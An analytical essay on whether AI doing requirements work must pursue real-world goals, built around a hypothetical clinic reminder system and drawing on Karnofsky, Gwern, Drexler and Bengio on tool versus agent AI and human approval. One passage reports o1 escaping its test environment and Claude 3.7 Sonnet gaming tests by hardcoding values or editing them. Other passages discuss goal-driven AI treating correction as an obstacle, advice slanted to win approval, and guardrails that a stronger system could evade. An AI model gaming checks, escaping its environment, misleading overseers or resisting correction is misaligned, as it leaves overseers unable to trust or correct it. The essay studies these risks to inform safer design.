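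Anthropic compiled the index from Slack messages and other internal records, and used its own models to rate the work. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk of having AI evaluate AI's work and the lack of a standard method. A steady bias in the ratings would have raised the February figure too, so it probably does not explain the whole increase, but the exact numbers deserve little weight.

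ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) describes a later, broader review of Anthropic's progress by Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), an outside nonprofit that had access to internal data and interviewed staff. METR concluded that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. According to Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, METR also concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training models on its own. Anthropic removed much of the detail before publication, and McCandlish accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check.

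OpenAI announced in its September report that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But over the previous six months, more than half of the agents' successes on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had required at least one human intervention, according to Irtafax's *OpenAI заявила, що її AI-агенти вже виконують у 3,1 раза більше роботи*, a Ukrainian article on the report.

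The November instalment of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that between March and October, agents' success rate at finishing tasks by themselves rose from 13 to 35 per cent for tasks of four to eight hours, and from 23 to 46 per cent for those of two to four hours. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports the company's warning that researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over, which could explain part of the rise.

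Agents succeeded alone on 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but on only 25 per cent of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. This does not fit the idea that AI will master code before taking on the work around it.

AI has also started to contribute some of the ideas. According to Infobae, the researchers on the first and largest stage of training credited people with every central idea behind GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some of them said they developed ideas in conversation with Codex. One credited it with key insights, and another said their own idea worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers on later training and on safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road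 to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that agents rarely did high-level planning in the data up to August.

At both companies, AI has taken over some work that once needed a skilled person's judgement, while people have kept the authority to direct it. But an AI laboratory is a poor guide to what would happen in a clinic, because researchers are often their own clients and much of what their colleagues know is already in the company's records. The figures are therefore better evidence of AI moving into design and research judgement than of AI finding out what strangers need.

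Anthropic also studied users outside the company, covering about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by some 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. It estimated from freelance job postings that the value of the typical task rose by about 25 per cent over the seven months. People were apparently handing over more substantial work, although the value of a task does not show who worked out what to build.

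By 2025 both OpenAI and Anthropic were recruiting "forward deployed engineers", a title made popular by the data company Palantir for engineers who work closely with a customer's staff. This is further evidence that people keep the world-facing part, because the companies would have little reason to send engineers if they believed their models could find out by themselves what customers need. But these engineers may also help to bring AI into that part, since one sent to the clinic would spend some of the visit connecting the agent to the calendar and the telephone line.

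### The gaps in a specification

So far, AI has moved beyond the code only where somebody chose to let it. A supplier automates its interviews, a manager grants access to messages, or a developer chooses what to train a model for. Suppose the clinic wants none of this. It keeps the agent in a sandbox with invented patients and gives it a one-sentence instruction to text the number on file 24 hours before each visit. The manager intends to make every decision about patients herself.

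The agent still has to write a program that does something in cases the sentence does not settle. A patient may book at noon for the next morning, when the time for the reminder has already passed, and even sending nothing is a policy towards that patient. If the phone company rejects a text, the program can try again, give up and tell the receptionist, or give up without telling anyone. A fifteen-year-old's reminder could go to the child or to a parent, and the text could name the clinic or leave it out. With three ways to handle a rejected text and two ways to handle each of the other choices, there are 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 different programs, and a reasonable reader could accept any of them as what the manager asked for. The agent has to write one of them even though she has not chosen.

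Human programmers have always filled such gaps too, often badly, but a programmer may notice the case of the fifteen-year-old and ask the manager. In tests of whether models ask for clarification, they often guessed when nobody told them to ask. *The Specification Paradox*, which otherwise argues that people keep the essential part, concedes that AI "transforms ambiguity into executable behavior". It also describes how a single guess can spread. If the agent decides to text the child, it may write a test that expects this and a manual that describes it. Anyone who checks the program later will find that the code, the test and the manual agree, and will see no sign that the clinic's staff never considered the question.

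The clinic could tell the agent to stop and ask at every gap, but the agent would first have to recognise each one, and a teenager's record may look like any other to an agent working with invented patients. It would also find many gaps that hardly matter. At two minutes each, 200 questions would take the manager almost seven hours, and she would probably tell the agent to use its judgement long before finishing. A short list of the most important assumptions would suit her better, but the agent would then decide which ones are important. A specification with no gaps would have to settle everything the program does, so writing it would be much like writing the program.

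Unlike the other routes, this one operates even when people mean to keep the essential part. It needs no new access, no change in training and no wish to save money on the manager's time. It also leaves the agent confined, because the agent learns nothing about real patients and its choices affect them only if the manager installs the program. People can therefore keep the right to decide while an AI in a sandbox makes many of the decisions, so the two outcomes in the fourth step can happen together. The manager can still decide that a fifteen-year-old's reminder should go to a parent, but only if somebody tells her that the program has been texting the child.

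## Does working out what to build require steering outcomes?

An AI that phones the clinic's patients to ask why they stayed at home is dealing with the world outside the code, but it may aim only to learn the answer. The danger MIRI describes comes from steering outcomes. To get from dealing with the outside world to steering outcomes, the confinement argument needs more than the fact that much of what software must do depends on people.

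### Four jobs for an AI at the clinic

The clinic could give an AI any of four jobs.

| Job | Example | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing facts about patients | It reads the calendar and the phone company's delivery reports. | Its information about the clinic is correct. |
| Asking questions | It asks the receptionist which families share a phone. | It learns something it needed to know. |
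| Proposing a specification | It drafts a rule for shared phones, and the manager accepts or rejects it. | The rule would reduce missed visits if the clinic adopted it. |
| Acting to cut missed appointments | It uses the telephone line, calendar and records as it thinks best. | Fewer patients miss their visits. |

Only the last job gives the AI the goal of bringing about a particular state of the world. Proposing a specification comes close, because writing a good rule for shared phones requires predicting how families will respond to it. But an accountant can work out how a firm could halve its tax bill without moving any money, and an AI can likewise predict a rule's effects without trying to bring them about.

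The same action can serve different jobs. A call to ask a patient about her last missed visit may also remind her of her next appointment. The reminder doesn't help an AI whose job is to ask questions, and it can stop calling once it has its answers, but an AI whose job is to reduce missed visits might call her every week, using the question as a pretext to remind her.

### Being given S or being given R

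In the formula W, S ⊢ R, the requirement R follows from the world assumptions W and the specification S. An agent that receives S has to make the machine satisfy it. If S calls for a text 24 hours before each visit, the agent is finished once the machine sends those texts on schedule, and it isn't penalized if half the phone numbers on file are wrong.

An agent that receives R has to make fewer patients miss their appointments, by whatever means it has. It can choose S, and it can also change the facts that W describes, which a programmer working from S takes as given. If a patient's phone number on file is wrong, the agent can find the right one, and if a reminder isn't enough to get the patient to the clinic, it can book a taxi. Its task never ends, because some patients will miss appointments next month too. If the manager takes away the telephone line, more patients will probably miss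 their appointments, so MIRI's claim that a goal-oriented system treats correction as an obstacle has more force here than for an agent that receives S.

The manager can also pose R as a question, asking the AI which specification would reduce missed visits if certain assumptions hold. The AI can answer with a document. It then reasons about R without having R as its objective, so it is proposing a specification rather than acting to achieve R.

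Even an order to achieve R can have narrow limits. The manager might tell the agent to bring missed visits below 50 a month by the end of March, using only text messages and without changing the patient list. Drexler expects developers to set limits of this kind. The agent still steers an outcome, as a thermostat does. The danger grows with the range of means the agent may use and with its ability to get around the limits.

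### What else has to be true

Contact with patients and staff is enough for an AI to propose specifications. For it to end up acting on R, the argument needs further premises:

- The world assumptions keep changing, so somebody has to learn from the program in use.
- Developers train the AI on whether R comes about, or customers judge it by that.
- People drop their approval of the AI's proposals because approval is slow.

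Changing assumptions create only a need for new information, which a person could supply. Training can turn R into the AI's objective, and dropping the need for approval lets the AI act on that objective by itself. All three premises appear in an AI safety debate that is much older than coding agents.

### A tool that reports and an agent that acts

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute (now MIRI) for neglecting the difference between a tool and an agent. *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces his argument. Both a tool and an agent first calculate which action would maximise some parameter, given a set of data. The agent then carries out that action, whereas the tool shows it to a person, together with its likely consequences and some alternatives. His example of a tool is Google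 Maps, which scores several routes and displays the best one, and has no reason to trick the driver into taking it. Karnofsky observed that programmers can separate calculating from executing in nearly all modern software, and he thought this should be the default picture of general AI too.

In requirements work, P could be the number of visits that patients keep, D the clinic's records, and A a specification. Karnofsky's tool would then propose specifications. *Tools versus agents* illustrates his idea with an AI that must prevent human suffering and proposes two plans, killing all humans or curing all diseases. A person who sees both can easily reject the first. The clinic's AI might similarly propose removing patients who often miss visits from the clinic's list or correcting their phone numbers.

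The manager can reject the bad plan only if she recognises that it is bad. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern Branwen's reply to Karnofsky, repeats a warning from Stuart Armstrong, another writer on AI risk, that a summary may omit the drawback that matters most to people or make the plan look as attractive as possible. The manager could easily mistake a proposal to "limit bookings to active patients" for tidying up.

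Some critics told Karnofsky that a tool would need to collect data, and that collecting data is itself an action. Karnofsky answered that a tool can take its existing data as fixed and, if more data would help, explain what to collect and why. At the clinic, the AI might report that many phone numbers look old and suggest that the receptionist ring 50 patients. So continuing changes in W do not by themselves force anyone to let the AI act, but if it cannot act, a person has to collect the data before each new discovery.

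Gwern replies that a system learns more when it can choose its own actions. In statistics, for example, a trial that adapts as results come in can often stop much earlier than one with a fixed plan. Suppose 8 per cent of the clinic's patients miss their visits after one wording of the reminder, and 12 per cent after another. If the clinic sends each wording to 500 patients, the 1,000 patients miss 100 visits. If it sends each wording to 100 patients and then sends the other 800 whichever did better, they miss only 84, provided it picks the better wording. It would pick the worse one by chance about one time in six.

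This is a real advantage, but the manager can keep it without letting the AI act however it chooses. She can approve both wordings and the rule for switching between them, so that S includes the rule. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) also argues that an AI can design good experiments from its predictions alone, without being an agent that pursues goals.

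Gwern's claim that agents will be more intelligent than tools also covers many choices that don't involve patients, such as which part of an input to concentrate on, how long to compute, and which data to train on. An AI could make all these choices inside a sandbox. Only his last category, experimenting on the environment, would give it a reason to use the clinic's telephone line.

### Does training for hard work produce goals?

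Customers mostly want R. Gwern says people want to be at their destination without driving, rather than to get good advice about the route. Payment for outcomes and training in simulated clinics would both push an AI towards R.

Some researchers want to move training in this direction for reasons unrelated to safety. In *From Prediction to Action*, Gupta describes predicting one output from one input as a stand-in for economically useful work, which takes a sequence of actions that each change the situation for the next. He wants AI research in 2026 to turn to long, realistic tasks that require such sequences. A model trained on them would practice dealing with the consequences of its own actions, as an AI running the clinic's reminders would have to do.

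*Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, argues that training an AI to be more effective tends to make it more driven and agent-like, and that longer tasks call for more initiative. It mentions that OpenAI's o1 broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests, and that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes cheated on programming tasks by returning the values a test expected or by changing the test.

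Both models were working on technical tasks, and nobody had told them to improve anything in the wider world, so these cases are weak evidence that difficult work gives an AI aims about patients or companies. They are better evidence against relying on S for confinement, because o1 went outside its assigned environment to reach a technical target. An agent that only has to pass the clinic's tests could do the same.

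*Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* claims more generally that AI's weakness at long tasks, such as novel large-scale engineering projects, is more or less the same fact as its lack of wanting. The post uses "wanting" purely to describe a pattern of behaviour, so even a chess program wants to win in this sense.

If so, the size of the project matters. Asking a receptionist about shared phones takes minutes and little persistence. Software for a hospital network may take three years, during which the director who ordered it leaves, a supplier changes its system, and the nurses refuse to use the first version. Someone has to keep pursuing R through all of this. When Kirgis and colleagues gave research questions to AI agents, the agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours, so they may have lacked the persistence that long projects require.

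But a project that needs steering may not need a single AI to steer it. The hospital can leave R with a committee of people who divide the work into tasks of a few days and give each AI a specification for its task. This is close to Drexler's picture of AI services, in which no component's task is to optimise the state of the world. It works as long as people can divide the project sensibly and judge the pieces. If nobody can tell whether a piece is any good until the whole system has run for a year, the committee has to guess and may be tempted to let an AI coordinate everything. A port such as Bun's needs little of this steering, however large the program is.

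Bengio and colleagues want to avoid the problem by building an AI without goals. They say that a dangerous agent needs intelligence, goals and affordances (possible ways to act on the world), and that removing any one of these would prevent most kinds of loss of control. One part of their proposed system, called Scientist AI, generates theories that explain the available data. The other receives a question and a possible answer, and uses the theories to estimate how probable the answer is.

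Such a system would suit the part of requirements work that concerns W. The manager could ask how likely a reminder is to prevent a missed visit. If the number on file is correct in 40 per cent of cases, and a reminder is enough to bring in 25 per cent of the patients it reaches, the answer is 0.4 × 0.25, or 10 per cent. She would learn before anyone wrote the program that it would probably prevent fewer missed visits than she hoped, and the system would have no preference about whether she went ahead.

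The Scientist AI was a research plan in 2025, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that researchers had tried the underlying methods only on short theories in particular fields. They also point out that a user could turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do to reach a goal, carrying out the answers and feeding back the results. If the manager asks each Monday how to cut missed visits, does whatever the system suggests and reports the new figures on Friday, the clinic and the system together steer the outcome, although the software has no goal of its own.

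### Advice that does not try to persuade

A proposal can change what the manager does, so an AI that proposes specifications might steer the clinic through her. Drexler answers that developers should optimise advice for the result it would have if the client accepted it, not for the result of giving it.

Suppose the AI has two ideas. Having the receptionist correct every phone number would prevent 60 missed visits a month, but it would take her weeks, and there is a 40 per cent chance that the manager would agree. Offering afternoon visits to patients who rely on the bus would prevent 30, and there is a 90 per cent chance that the manager would agree. An AI optimised for results compares 0.4 × 60 = 24 with 0.9 × 30 = 27, so it recommends afternoon visits. It could do better by recommending the phone number corrections and hiding how long they would take. If that raised the chance of agreement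 to 90 per cent, the expected number of missed visits prevented would be 54 a month.

An AI that follows Drexler's rule compares 60 with 30 and recommends the phone calls. It does not factor in the chance that the manager will agree, so it gains nothing by misleading her about the work involved.

The rule must also hold during training, however. If a developer scores every proposal by the clinic's later attendance, including proposals that the manager rejected, the AI again gains by persuading her. Drexler himself warns that competition may reward systems for giving appealing advice, whether or not the advice is good, much as it rewards false news stories that attract attention.

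Honest advice can also lead a user to let an AI act. *Tools want to become agents* argues that a tool looking for the best plan will consider every resource its user has, including itself, which is one of the most powerful. The clinic's AI might correctly point out that it could ring all the patients in an afternoon, while the receptionist would need weeks. Drexler's rule does not prevent this recommendation, because it may well be the best one if the manager accepts it. She would then have to decide whether to let the AI act on its proposal.

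### People own R and approve S

Suppose the manager declines and limits the AI's role instead. Only she can change R. The AI reads what she gives it, asks the staff questions, and proposes an S, along with the assumptions it depends on. If she approves, the AI builds the program in a sandbox and she installs it. The receptionist then reports what happened, and the next round begins.

Drexler sketches a similar design system. One layer talks with the client, a second turns informal ideas into technical specifications, and a third generates designs and tests them in simulation. He regards human oversight of such a system as valuable rather than an impediment, because finding out what people want is part of designing something for them. This seems right for the clinic, since only the manager can say whether to double-book.

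The arrangement adds delay. If the manager takes three days to approve a change and the clinic needs 30 days to see whether it worked, each round takes 33 days. Dropping her approval would make the rounds only 1.1 times as fast. In Gwern's example, high-frequency trading, firms buy and sell within fractions of a second. If a person accounted for half the delay in each decision, removing that person would double the speed, and no firm could keep one and stay competitive.

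But a trading firm can act fast without handing R to an AI. People can approve a program's trading rules, and the program can then apply them to thousands of trades. Likewise, when a patient cancels at eight in the morning, a clinic's program can offer the slot to the next person on the waiting list within seconds, because the manager approved that rule in March. Drexler similarly distinguishes tactical decisions, where speed favours control by AI, from strategic ones, where people have time to choose. Needing approval becomes a serious handicap when S itself has to change quickly, as it might at a bank where fraudsters try a new trick every few hours.

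A bigger problem is that the manager will miss some errors, and how many she misses depends on how much she has to read. Suppose one proposal in 50 contains a harmful choice. If she reads ten a month and catches 80 per cent of the harmful choices, she misses one about every two years. If the AI sends her 200 a month and she catches only 30 per cent, she misses almost three every month. These rates are invented, but reviewers at the company that doubled its pull requests did comment on a much smaller share of changes as their load grew.

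Gwern uses chess to argue that people who check an AI's work eventually become a burden. In "advanced chess", people play with the help of a program. At first grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later the human players mostly chose among its suggestions, and from about 2007 they increasingly lost games through their own mistakes, some as trivial as clicking the wrong square. The comparison fits only part of the manager's work, because a chess program already has the whole of R and the clinic's AI does not. The manager therefore contributes something when she rejects a policy she dislikes, even if the AI predicts attendance much better than she does.

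An AI could help her to check. Bengio and colleagues suggest a guardrail, a second system that estimates the probability that an action will cause harm and blocks the action if that probability is above a set limit. It would average over every plausible explanation of the facts rather than assume the most likely one. Suppose a reminder is due to be texted to a fifteen-year-old, and there is a 60 per cent chance that the number on file is the teenager's own and a 40 per cent chance that it belongs to a parent. If the chance of harm is 1 per cent in the first case and 20 per cent in the second, the average is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 20, or 8.6 per cent. With a limit of 5 per cent, the guardrail would stop the text and the manager could decide. A system that assumed the more likely case would estimate the risk at 1 per cent and send the text.

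Drexler proposes a similar way to save people's attention. An AI that predicts both what people will approve of and what will concern them can ask for advice when a choice is likely to concern them and the AI is unsure of their answer. The manager might then get five questions a month instead of 200. But both methods depend on someone having noticed that some numbers belong to parents. Bengio and colleagues add that the guardrail must be at least as capable as the system it checks, or that system may get around it. The clinic would therefore need two very capable AIs and would have to trust one of them.

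### When a competitor drops the approval step

A supplier that still requires the manager's approval may lose customers to one that doesn't. The rival's agent could revise the reminders every night and take none of the manager's time. Gwern accepts that regulation, unusual situations and fear of rare disasters may slow the spread of agents, but he thinks there will always be pressure to adopt them. As an example, he says the United States military insisted that it would keep a person in control of its drones, but by 2019 had begun to discuss autonomous weapons that people would only audit afterwards.

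In 2012, Karnofsky responded to a version of this objection, which was that people would build agents to gain power before their rivals did. He argued that anyone willing to ignore ordinary caution was unlikely to apply a theory of safe goals, so the remedy was to prevent people from launching unsafe agents. His answer addresses who should solve the problem, and it concedes that a safe design may lose to an unsafe one.

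Drexler is more optimistic about important decisions. He argues that an AI that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options, so a leader who keeps the choice gives up little and avoids the risk that the AI chooses something people would not want. He therefore expects senior decision makers to keep their authority. His argument is persuasive for a hospital director choosing between two booking systems, but weaker for the hundreds of small choices in a specification, where nobody's authority is visibly at stake and approval is mostly a chore.

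People may also relax the arrangement for good reasons. Karnofsky suggested that a tool could skip particular steps of human review once experience had shown those steps worked as intended. After a year without complaints, the manager might let the AI change the wording of texts, then their timing, and then which patients are double-booked. If the AI also receives the attendance figures and adjusts all three to improve attendance, it is acting on R, even though each permission seemed reasonable when she gave it. She could avoid this by setting a range for each choice, such as no more than two texts per visit, and by keeping double-booking for herself.

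Bengio and colleagues think only global coordination can end such a race among the companies that build the most capable systems. They hope that safer systems with many of the same benefits would make agreement easier. A clinic's suppliers have a smaller problem, because a national regulator can set rules for their market. The regulator could require someone at the clinic to approve any change in how the program treats patients. That rule would bind careless suppliers as well as careful ones, but the manager could still approve changes without reading them.
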